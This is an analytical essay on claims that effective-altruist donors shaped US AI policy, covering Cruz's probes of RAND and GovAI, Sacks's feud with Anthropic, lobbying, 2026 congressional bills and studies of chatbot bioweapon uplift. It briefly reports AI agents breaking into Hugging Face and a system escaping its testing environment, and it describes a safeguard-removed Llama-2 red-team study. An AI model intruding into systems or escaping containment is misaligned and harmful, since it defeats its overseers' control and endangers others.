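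Cruz departed most clearly from the sources when he called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI, citing Bordelon's February 2024 article on lobbying by AI-safety groups. Open Philanthropy gives away money from Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, not from the companies, and it had paid OpenAI $30 million. Moskovitz did own shares in Anthropic, a real financial tie that Cruz could have described accurately.

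He also cited Tasha McCauley, who held a part-time post at RAND and had recently left OpenAI's board, as a link to a company that benefited from the order. But McCauley was unlikely to be acting for OpenAI's commercial interests. She left after the board tried and failed to dismiss Sam Altman, and she later warned publicly that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves.

### From AI safety to censorship

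Most of the letter was about speech. Cruz began with the Biden administration's efforts to persuade social media companies to remove posts about Covid and other subjects, which he called censorship. He presented AI regulation as "a new opportunity to spy on Americans and restrict speech". He connected the two by citing Vice President Kamala Harris, by then the Democratic candidate for president, who had spoken about AI and disinformation at the time of the British summit. He also cited RAND, which had done research on misinformation for the Department of Homeland Security.

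RAND did do this work under two department contracts, one in 2021 to study which of the department's missions misinformation could harm and one in 2022 to plan further research. In an April 2024 paper, two RAND researchers suggested that the government could set "requirements for basic content moderation regimes" for AI. People who fear official control of speech have reason to object to that proposal, but the paper came out six months after Biden signed the order, and the contracts paid for research. Cruz wrote that RAND had partnered with the administration "to censor Americans' online speech", though none of his examples involved RAND removing a post or asking anyone else to remove one.

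Cruz's reading of the order had the same problem. Section 4 was mostly about dangerous models, including any that could help someone make biological weapons, but he described it as a plan to control speech. On content, it mainly asked the Commerce Department to study ways to label and detect material made by AI. Cruz barely mentioned weapons in his letter.

### The Centre for the Governance of AI and the foreign agents law

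Two weeks after the election, Cruz asked Attorney General Merrick Garland whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group founded in Oxford, should have registered as a foreign agent. The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government, organisation or individual to register with the Justice Department and disclose the relationship, the work and the payments. It does not forbid the work, and it exempts some people, such as those engaged only in academic or scientific activities.

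In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, Cruz cited these activities:

- hosting an invitation-only conference in San Francisco with the UK AI Safety Institute, on safety rules for frontier AI
- sending comments to federal agencies that had asked the public for views on AI policy
- speaking at the Senate's AI Insight Forum
- lobbying policymakers in Washington in person
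- apparently helping to shape draft guidance on the misuse of AI models from the standards agency, NIST
- belonging to the US AI Safety Institute's consortium of outside partners

Cruz's source for the comments, the forum and the meetings was the Centre's own annual report, so the Centre was not hiding that it tried to influence American policy. The legal question was whom it was doing this for. Cruz called the Centre a "principal of a foreign agent", but under the Act the principal is the foreign party and the agent is the one who registers. *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (2024), an alert from the law firm Wiley, gave a more workable version of the claim, in which the Centre's American branch acts for its British leadership. Cruz's evidence for this was that the director lives in Britain, most of the board are foreign citizens, and the American branch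 has only a "virtual office".

Cruz had much less evidence that a foreign government was directing the Centre. The Centre collaborated on research with the UK AI Safety Institute and shared a conference with it, but he cited no instruction from British officials to lobby anyone in Washington. He also did not mention Open Philanthropy, an American funder of the Centre, although he had written to RAND about it ten weeks earlier.

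The Act is so broad that his argument can't be dismissed outright. According to Covington's *FARA* (2026), a law firm's guide, a literal reading could require registration even for some routine work by think tanks, charities and universities. That reading would also cover many other foreign nonprofits that answer a request for comments or testify before Congress, including groups that oppose regulation.

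In reply, a spokesperson for the Centre told Reuters that it was "a strictly independent organisation" and would cooperate fully with the authorities if required (Reuters report in Business Day, *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence*).

No action against the Centre has become public. Wiley thought the letter might bring closer attention from the Justice Department in 2025, but Pam Bondi, Trump's attorney general, told prosecutors to limit criminal charges under the Act to conduct resembling "more traditional espionage", according to Saul Ewing's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act*. The registration unit was to concentrate on civil enforcement and guidance, so it could still have written to the Centre. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* the director called 2025 its most productive research year yet. Cruz's own party ran the department by then, so its apparent inaction suggests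 that officials did not consider the case urgent, though they may never have decided whether he was right about the law.

As chairman, Cruz raised censorship again, but with a different target. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* concerns the Future of Privacy Forum, which had received federal grants to help agencies "support the equitable use of AI". He argued that the real aim was a framework for policing speech. Fair treatment by AI systems was a priority for the people who had criticised Open Philanthropy's network in 2023, so Cruz was now investigating a group on their side of the argument.

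### Sacks and the claim of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist known as the "AI czar", became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. He complained mainly about Anthropic. On 14 October 2025, replying on X to a post by the company's co-founder Jack Clark, he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Sacks meant that Anthropic frightened officials into writing rules that it could meet more easily than its competitors. He also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

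Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later the company's chief executive responded more fully in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He defended Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. Amodei said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the law's exemption for companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He added that damaging start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

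The exemption is the stronger argument because it spares almost every company that Sacks said he was protecting. The point about customers does not answer the charge, which concerns rival developers. A start-up that builds a legal research tool on Claude, Anthropic's model, pays Anthropic, but one that trains its own large model competes with it. Even so, this particular law would be a poor way to shut out competitors, because a company that reaches $500 million in revenue can afford to publish a safety protocol.

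Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, had followed corporate claims for many years and judged that Clark and Amodei were not faking their fears. In Albergotti (2025), *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, he called Sacks's theory convenient for the White House and for some of Anthropic's competitors. If he is right, Anthropic did not invent its warnings to win favourable rules, though its leaders could still benefit from rules they sincerely support.

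The argument resumed in August 2026, after Sacks had left the post. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that Sacks repeated the capture charge on his podcast and warned that a federal regulator would leave AI models queuing for approval, like drivers at a state motor vehicle office. Amodei said Anthropic tried to propose rules that slowed the leading companies and helped smaller ones, and that the effect of regulation "really depends" on what it consists of. Kahn mostly sided with Amodei, pointing out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants even though large chains can probably meet food safety rules more easily.

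Sacks's two complaints are consistent only under certain conditions, since a queue for approval would delay Anthropic's models too. Suppose regulation shrinks a $100 billion market to $80 billion but drives out enough competitors to raise Anthropic's share from 30 to 40 percent. Anthropic's sales would then rise from $30 billion to $32 billion. That is possible, but Sacks would have to show that the rules Anthropic supports cost its competitors much more than they cost Anthropic, and a revenue exemption makes that harder.

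### The "Doomer Industrial Complex" and the polls

In November 2025 Sacks extended the charge from one company to a movement. He blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy effective altruists who had spent $1 billion. He relied on the technology-culture researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk. She traced much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who was later convicted of fraud. Open Philanthropy was "by far" the largest donor.

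Open Philanthropy told Fortune that much of its work promoted science and technology because both had greatly improved human life. It also said that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of AI's risks. It did not dispute the total. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, objected that hundreds of university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs could use similar language without coordinating. Weiss-Blatt's evidence on the money is stronger than her evidence of coordination, since a donor can fund a hundred groups that have no contact with each other.

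Sacks cited a poll as proof that the money had changed public opinion. In it, 83 percent of respondents in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI did more good than harm. The comparison can't support his claim, because the two countries also differ in their press, politics and recent economic growth, any of which could explain part of the gap. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI had published the same figures earlier that year, from an Ipsos survey of more than 30 countries. In that survey the figure was 40 percent in Canada and 36 percent in the Netherlands, and it is hard to see how a campaign aimed at Washington could have made the Dutch warier than Americans. The American figure had also risen four points since 2022, while the donors were spending heavily.

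Adelstein made a different objection, that ordinary people worried about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not the fears the donors paid to publicise. This was less true a year later. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger thezvi, who himself fears an AI catastrophe, quoted October 2026 figures from David Shor, a Democratic pollster. About 80 percent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause widespread job losses, and 64 percent that it could threaten humanity's survival, which was the donors' fear.

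Even so, Sacks's explanation doesn't fit the timing, because the grants were spread over a decade and the change in opinion was sudden. According to Shor, AI's importance to voters grew as much in one week as in the whole year before. The change came soon after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a public warning, and OpenAI's experimental agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, in July.

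The Stanford Review reported that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had helped organise a July letter in which 1,300 employees of AI companies called for a slowdown. Encode's funders included groups linked to Tallinn. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist attending an effective altruism conference that autumn, credited the movement with much the same thing Sacks blamed it for. He told AFP that without its pioneers nobody would take AI safety very seriously today. This is weak evidence, since he was praising people he admired, but the movement can hardly claim both to have warned the public and to have had no effect on opinion.

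### Official statements and campaign reports in 2026

The clearest official act to name effective altruism came on 27 February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In a post reproduced in *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (Peacock, 2026), he accused the company of trying to "strong-arm the United States military" while "cloaked in the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that it had asked for two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

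Neither exception had much to do with donors, fellows or human extinction. Objections to mass surveillance are closer to the concerns of civil rights groups. Hegseth used the movement's name to question Anthropic's sincerity, but his decision did not depend on any finding about the movement.

By September the attacks had become a theme for the administration. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that several leading administration figures had criticised the movement in the same week. A White House memo accused effective altruists of preferring "shrimp over families", according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). The joke refers to some members' donations to improve the lives of farmed animals, one of the movement's three main causes along with global poverty and catastrophic risk. Zachary Robinson,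 who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, answered that its ideas were "just strange enough" for people to sincerely misinterpret them, and that the movement could explain them better. AFP also reported that Amodei now distances himself from effective altruism.

Campaign groups gave much larger figures. *The $43 Billion Machine*, by the conservative group Bull Moose Project, described effective-altruist donors and the people behind Anthropic as a single political machine. Only $5.9 billion of the total had been spent. The remaining $37.8 billion, about 86 percent, consisted of pledges, including promises by Anthropic's seven founders to give away 80 percent of their wealth.

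Bull Moose also counted $3.9 billion in grants by Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's new name, without separating AI grants from the rest. Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the organisation, put all donors' spending on AI risk at just over $1 billion, so most of the $3.9 billion must have gone to other causes. Bull Moose's list of front organisations included the Tides Foundation and Arabella Advisors, which manage money for various progressive causes. Including them broadened the report from AI policy to Democratic donors in general.

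It counted $135 million in political donations by Moskovitz, all of it to Democrats, and found that 99.8 percent of the wider group's political giving also went to Democrats. This gives Republicans an understandable reason to distrust advisers he pays for. According to The Stanford Review, however, Anthropic was the largest contributor to the 2025–26 campaign of Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who works on AI legislation.

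The Bitcoin Policy Institute took up the idea of foreign influence that Cruz had raised in 2024. It traced opposition to American data centres to Chinese and Russian state media, nonprofits it considered aligned with the Chinese Communist Party, and a foreign billionaire's money. It mainly targeted supporters of a bill by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt data centre construction.

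### How the two versions differ

Republican officials and the critics of 2023 both cited Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND and other policy groups, its money for congressional fellows, Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic, and RAND's part in the executive order. Bull Moose's demand for closer scrutiny of fellowships continues the complaint that ethics experts made to Politico. But the officials and the earlier critics disagreed about what the network was doing.

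| | Critics in 2023 | Republican officials and allies, 2024–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains | OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading companies | Established AI companies (Cruz); Anthropic (Sacks); Democrats (Bull Moose) |
| Who loses | People harmed by today's AI systems; smaller developers | Start-ups; people whose speech officials might restrict; the United States in its race with China |
| Bias and misinformation | Real harms that the network neglects | Excuses for censorship |
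| What to do | Regulate existing harms; disclose who pays advisers | Regulate less; stop states from passing their own rules; investigate fellowships |

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, warned that licensing would protect the leading companies from smaller rivals, and Sacks says nearly the same about Anthropic. But he wants less regulation as a result, while she wanted regulation of the harms AI already causes.

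Cruz and the critics gave contradictory accounts of those harms. In 2023 the critics feared that RAND and the fellows would push bias and discrimination off the agenda. Cruz accused many of the same people of using bias and disinformation to control speech, and in the July letter he called "algorithmic discrimination" an "alarmist phrase". He also cited Bordelon's article there for the concerns about outside fellows, although the researchers Bordelon quoted took discrimination seriously and thought the network did not. The executive order fits the critics' description of the network better. Its work on discrimination lay mostly outside section 4 and drew partly on the blueprint that Suresh Venkatasubramanian, one of those researchers, had helped to write, so Cruz was blaming RAND for ideas that had come mostly from its opponents.

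China is the other point of conflict. In January 2026 Sacks argued that pessimism about AI could make America lose the race, according to Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026). Yet the policy that reporters most often connected with the network after 2023 was chip export controls, which hold back Chinese companies. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's chip export rule, as the Washington Examiner noted, while Anthropic asked to keep the controls. Amodei argued that filling China's data centres with American chips was a greater danger to the American lead than a state law that covers only the largest companies.

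## How lawmakers treated catastrophic-risk arguments after the charges

In September 2026, while the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism, Ted Cruz was helping to write a Senate bill to prevent AI catastrophes. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Cruz was in talks with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their bill would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, though companies could challenge the decision in federal court. Two years earlier, Cruz had attacked RAND over an executive order that gave the government no such power. He had pressed the charge of effective-altruist influence harder than any other senator, so his work on the bill suggests that the charge had not turned lawmakers against the whole idea of catastrophic risk.

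By 2026, however, AI systems were far more capable, and events may have outweighed any effect the charge once had. The months just after the first press reports are a better place to look for it.

### What lawmakers said, and when

Politico published its article on the Horizon fellows on 13 October 2023. Most of the remarks in the table come from its December feature, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, and its May 2024 article on industry lobbying.

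| Date | Lawmaker | Position |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Rep. Ted Lieu (Democrat, California) | "Freaked out" by AI; wants regulation |
| September 2023 | Sen. Mitt Romney (Republican, Utah) | More "terrified" about AI than hopeful |
| September 2023 | Sen. Maggie Hassan (Democrat, New Hampshire) | Also more focused on the potential downsides |
| September 2023 | Sen. Cory Booker (Democrat, New Jersey) | Concerned about existential risk, but finds the AI already in use more pressing |
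| October 2023 | Sen. Chuck Schumer (Democrat, New York) | Experts disagree, but with a danger this severe "we can't take the risk" |
| October 2023 | Rep. Valerie Foushee (Democrat, North Carolina) | Existential risks are "distractions pulled from the world of science fiction" |
| November 2023 | Lieu | Unsure that AI poses the threats campaigners describe |
| December 2023 | Sen. Mike Rounds (Republican, South Dakota) | Fears AI-assisted biological war, but will not put significant brakes on American companies |
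| Spring 2024 | Rep. Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) | Licensing is "the wrong path"; the risks do not include "an army of evil robots" |
| Spring 2024 | Sen. Todd Young (Republican, Indiana) | The government's steps so far are "by-and-large appropriate" |
| Spring 2024 | Lieu | Needs to know "what is the threat or the harm" before legislating |

Some of the scepticism came before the charges. Booker explained his in September by saying that AI was already screening résumés and choosing the advertisements people saw. Foushee wanted Congress to concentrate on bias, privacy, cybersecurity and disinformation. Both are Black, and Safiya Noble, who studies technology and race at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Politico it was no surprise that members of the Congressional Black Caucus were leading on near-term harms, which fell mostly on Black communities. No one in the table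 gave the funding of advisers as a reason for doubt. This is weak evidence that the funding didn't matter, because a senator who distrusted a briefing after reading Politico could simply have stopped taking them.

Some lawmakers still feared catastrophic risks after the charges. Rounds described his nightmare about biological war two months after Politico named his office as host to a Horizon fellow. In April 2024 Romney and three colleagues published a plan for federal oversight of the most powerful models, limited to biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. In December he and Hassan were among the sponsors of a bill based on the plan. The bill died when that Congress ended and Romney retired.

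Lieu is the nearest example of a lawmaker whose mind the charge could have changed. In November 2023 he wondered why so few of the people warning him about extinction ever asked him to regulate facial recognition, which was close to the critics' complaint. But he also said he thought these people were sincere, so he did not accept the harsher version of the charge, that the fear was a cover for commercial interests. His views may have changed less than his two best-known remarks suggest. In April 2023 he and Senator Ed Markey had introduced a bill to prevent AI from launching a nuclear weapon on its own. The bill addressed a specific catastrophe with a specific remedy, and a year later he was asking the campaigners to do the same.

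Lawmakers' clearest reactions to the charges concerned money and procedure. The House Science Committee asked NIST how it would choose its outside partners, and Cruz sent his letters to agencies and RAND. Neither action shows that a lawmaker came to think an AI disaster less likely.

### The industry's campaign and other explanations

Politico's May 2024 article instead attributed the cooler mood to a loosely coordinated campaign led by IBM and Meta. The campaign also included the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, smaller start-ups and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. The campaigners argued that AI was mainly a business opportunity and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. According to Politico, they had already persuaded key lawmakers to tone down their warnings.

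The best example was Obernolte, who made his remarks after months of conversations with IBM and its allies. Like Politico's evidence on the Horizon fellows, this establishes contact and a later opinion but not what the person thought beforehand. Obernolte is a computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI, so he could easily have concluded without IBM's help that an AI uprising was not imminent.

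The lobbying began before the charges. Five weeks before his article on Horizon, Bordelon (2023) reported that technology lobbyists were pressing Congress and spreading to state capitals to prevent stricter rules. In California they were helping to shape the main AI bill.

The consumer group Public Citizen searched House disclosure forms and counted 3,410 lobbyists working on AI in 2023, up from 1,552 the year before (Cheng and Tanglis 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*). It counted each person once per client, and the number of individuals was 2,136. Corporations and their trade groups hired 85 percent of the 3,410. The number who lobbied the White House rose from 323 in the first quarter to 931 in the last, so the growth was under way well before October.

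Still, these totals are a poor measure of opposition to rules on catastrophic risk. They include people who worked on self-driving cars and facial recognition, and a bank's lobbyist may have no opinion about the risk of extinction. ABC News gave better evidence of lobbyists' aims in 2024, when it reported that most AI lobbyists mainly wanted to convince Washington that fears about AI were overblown and that it should not copy the European Union's AI law.

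In November 2023, a month after the first Politico report, IBM's head of government affairs, Chris Padilla, told reporters that supporters of open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify, were "furious" and believed in "a cabal to kill open-source AI". In December, IBM and Meta launched an international consortium to promote such models. Some lawmakers may therefore have heard the charge from companies with a commercial reason to repeat it, which makes it very hard to separate the effects of the press from those of lobbying.

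The safety groups lobbied too. In February 2024, Politico reported on the first lobbyists for two nonprofits, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Center for AI Policy. Varun Krovi, who ran government relations for the Action Fund, told the AP that he offered answers to technical questions without asking for a vote on any bill, an approach he called "incredibly powerful". Craig Albright, the software industry's chief lobbyist, described his own work in almost the same terms. Both sides thought teaching lawmakers about AI was the best way to influence them, but the industry had many more people doing it.

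Fear of losing to China also predates the campaign and does not depend on lobbying. In 2023, Rounds gave it as his reason for refusing to slow American companies. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat, was still hearing the same argument against safety rules nearly three years later. Liccardo also complained that Congress was waiting for documented harm before acting, as it had with social media. In early 2024 nobody could identify a disaster that AI had caused, and this alone could explain why lawmakers who had taken the danger seriously the previous September had moved on to other subjects by the spring.

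### The Senate roadmap and the licensing plan

Schumer, Martin Heinrich, Rounds and Young published their *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Policy* on 15 May 2024, after nine closed forums with company heads, researchers and campaigners. They did not propose licensing. On catastrophic risk, they asked Senate committees to work out when companies should have to test a model before releasing it, and to assess how likely artificial general intelligence was and how dangerous it would be. They also asked the committees to address present harms by looking for gaps in civil rights and consumer protection law and considering rules on deepfakes, children's safety and privacy.

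Nearly all of the roadmap was encouragement to other senators. Its one large, definite figure was a spending target of at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence, taken from Eric Schmidt's National Security Commission on AI, on which RAND's Jason Matheny had also served. In response, a coalition of civil-society groups published a "shadow report" in which they demanded enforceable rules and blamed the large technology companies for the roadmap's weakness.

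Heinrich, Rounds and Young had all hosted Horizon fellows. If advisers had captured those three offices, they would surely have got more than a request for further study. The passage on artificial general intelligence might not have been there without them, but it is a very modest result for a network that supposedly dominated Washington.

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley's licensing plan fared worse. Their outline of September 2023 would have created an independent body to license companies that built advanced general-purpose models or used AI for purposes such as facial recognition. They did not turn the outline into a licensing bill before that Congress ended in January 2025. Obernolte's opposition in the House would have been a serious obstacle, and he thought many of his colleagues agreed with him.

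Both senators continued to take catastrophic risk seriously. In September 2025 they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department and bar companies from releasing an advanced model unless they took part. Hawley is a critic of the technology industry, so he was evidently not persuaded by the claim that such rules favour the leading companies. Their new bill had not become law by December 2026 either.

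### What Congress had drafted and enacted by the end of 2026

In July 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, moved the rules on the most powerful models out of their June draft and into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model contributes materially to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons that is not otherwise publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

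The bill's duties increase with the size of the company. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order, would have to publish a report on it and tell the government about serious safety incidents. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in recent spending on AI development would also need a published safety plan and a yearly audit. A company with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending would have to hire a government-licensed outside organisation to assess its safety continuously.

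No developer would need a licence, but the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day.

Obernolte had gone from ruling out evil robots to sponsoring a bill that covers models escaping human control, probably in part because the danger had become less hypothetical. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), his co-sponsor Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed out that an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. But the incident can't have prompted the bill, because Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption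 Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a very similar definition of catastrophic risk in the June version, seven weeks earlier. Critics might attribute the change to Anthropic's donations to Obernolte's campaign, though his bill would place its heaviest duties on companies of Anthropic's size.

Lobbying alone does not explain the events of 2026 well. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, argue that corporate lobbyists had "effectively throttled" federal regulation. Using a slightly broader method than Public Citizen's earlier count, they found 3,570 people lobbying on AI in 2025, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 percent in 2022. Yet congressional leaders made their strictest proposals after that peak. The industry was also no longer united. Sludge (2026) describes a campaign fund called Leading the Future with $125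 million, much of it from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, while Anthropic and Meta were funding others. Liccardo said that both the large developers and the safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits, which may be why those measures got into the bill.

Congress had still passed no general AI law, and on 2 December Keith (2026) described states as moving ahead without one (*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The FRONTIER Act was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had published no text when Reuters described their talks.

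The main obstacle was a dispute over whether a federal law should override state rules. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), which suggests that the industry does not always get its way. Democrats then won both chambers in November 2026. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that stricter state laws would survive, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Members of both parties had also formed a House caucus on AI safety, which had more than two dozen members and planned to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction.

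### Whether talk of catastrophe displaced present harms

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the critics' fear that warnings of catastrophe draw public attention away from AI's immediate harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits, and then rated their concern about various risks.

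People worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. If fear of one danger reduces fear of another, the effect should have shown up in a sample of this size, at least in the short term. The experiments are weaker evidence about the effect of years of repeated warnings, which is what Washington's critics were complaining about.

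Hoes and Gilardi's findings may also not carry over to legislators, who have limited time. A voter can become more concerned about biological weapons without becoming less concerned about bias, but a committee that spends three of its ten hearing days on biological weapons has only seven left for everything else. Legislators also hear from lobbyists, donors and party leaders, whose requests matter more to them than a headline does. Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, whereas the critics' complaint is about laws, budgets and staff. Lieu's puzzlement about facial recognition is some evidence of displacement among legislators, since the requests that reached him were lopsided.

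The research group AlgorithmWatch makes the contrary case at length in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp 2025). Loi, Müller and Spielkamp accept that long-term risks are real, but they object to the arithmetic of longtermism, because anyone who counts all future generations can never rank discrimination as highly as extinction. They add that extinction is a convenient subject for companies, because worrying about it requires nothing of them now.

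The arithmetic argument is correct for a strict longtermist, but few members of Congress seem to reason that way. Rounds feared a biological war in his own lifetime, and the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries is closer to an industrial accident than to human extinction. The convenience argument applies better to general statements about extinction than to a bill that could shut down a company's best product for 90 days. AlgorithmWatch also cites the Open Philanthropy fellow in Heinrich's office as proof of a direct channel of influence, but the roadmap Heinrich later co-wrote is poor evidence that this channel had much effect.

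Congress's record gives the critics little support. In July 2022 a House committee voted 53 to 2 to approve a national privacy bill that limited discriminatory algorithms. The vote came four months before ChatGPT's release, when hardly anyone in Congress was discussing extinction, yet the bill never reached the floor. The most notable AI-related harm that Congress has since legislated on is a present one. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which Cruz and Klobuchar sponsored, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images.

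Nobody seems to have sorted all of Congress's AI bills by the kind of harm they address, but partial counts suggest that bills on other subjects have advanced further than those on catastrophic risk. In December 2025 a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on online harms to children, including harms from chatbots (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The eleven bills from the Obernolte and Trahan package that cleared a House committee in July 2026 contained most of the rest of their draft, on subjects such as research funding, education and the workforce. The bill on catastrophic risk had not yet had a hearing. Hawley and Blumenthal have also sponsored a bill to make chatbots verify users' ages.

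Racial bias has fared much worse with lawmakers than children's safety or deepfakes, which lends some support to the critics of 2023. But party politics is the likelier cause, since many Republicans treat rules against algorithmic discrimination as a cover for censorship. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* describes a Senate draft by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that would require audits of high-risk systems for bias based on viewpoint or political affiliation.

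Bargaining over state laws could more directly put catastrophic risk ahead of present harms, because a state could lose protections against those harms in exchange for federal rules on catastrophe. Saxena reports that the wider Obernolte and Trahan draft would override a California law requiring developers to summarise their training data, which matters for copyright, and parts of another on labelling AI-made content. The narrower FRONTIER Act would override state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but not general laws, rules on how people use AI, or laws protecting children.

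In at least one case in 2026, a present-day concern displaced work on AI legislation: Cruz cancelled a committee vote planned for before the August recess because he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

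## What later evidence showed about the risks the critics called speculative

In 2023, critics of Open Philanthropy's network complained that its staff and grantees were warning officials about dangers they could not demonstrate: biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI systems that act outside their instructions, and human extinction. Researchers have since tested some of these warnings, so the lawmakers who drafted rules on catastrophic risk in 2026 had evidence that nobody had three years earlier. The results show how far those warnings have come true, but not whether there were good grounds for them in 2023.

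### The 2023 studies on biological weapons

Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher, objected that chatbots told a would-be bioterrorist nothing that a web search would not. In the study she most likely had in mind, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, June 2023), students with no scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how to cause a pandemic. From the answers, the researchers concluded that such models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible" once someone credibly identifies those agents, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

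The study had no comparison group, so it could not show whether chatbots add to the danger. That would have required giving other students an hour with a search engine and comparing the answers. Raji was therefore right about the main weakness of the evidence.

Her objection applies almost equally to a follow-up from the same circle of researchers that October. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, asked volunteers to pose as attackers and question two versions of Llama-2, a model that anyone can download. The ordinary version usually refused to help, while a version without safeguards gave some volunteers nearly all the key information. Again, no group worked without a chatbot. Gopal and colleagues answered that they were claiming only that chatbots made the information much easier for a non-expert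 to find and understand, not that it was unavailable elsewhere. That is plausible, but their experiment did not measure it.

The anonymous blogger 1a3orn made Raji's objection at greater length in *Propaganda or Science*, and added that even if chatbots do supply information that is hard to find, this matters only if a lack of information is what stops people from making weapons. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb, for instance, is getting refined uranium. The blogger also followed the citations on biological risk in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI and found that many led back to the study by Soice and colleagues. The paper stated in a footnote, however, that it was not claiming existing models were already too dangerous to publish.

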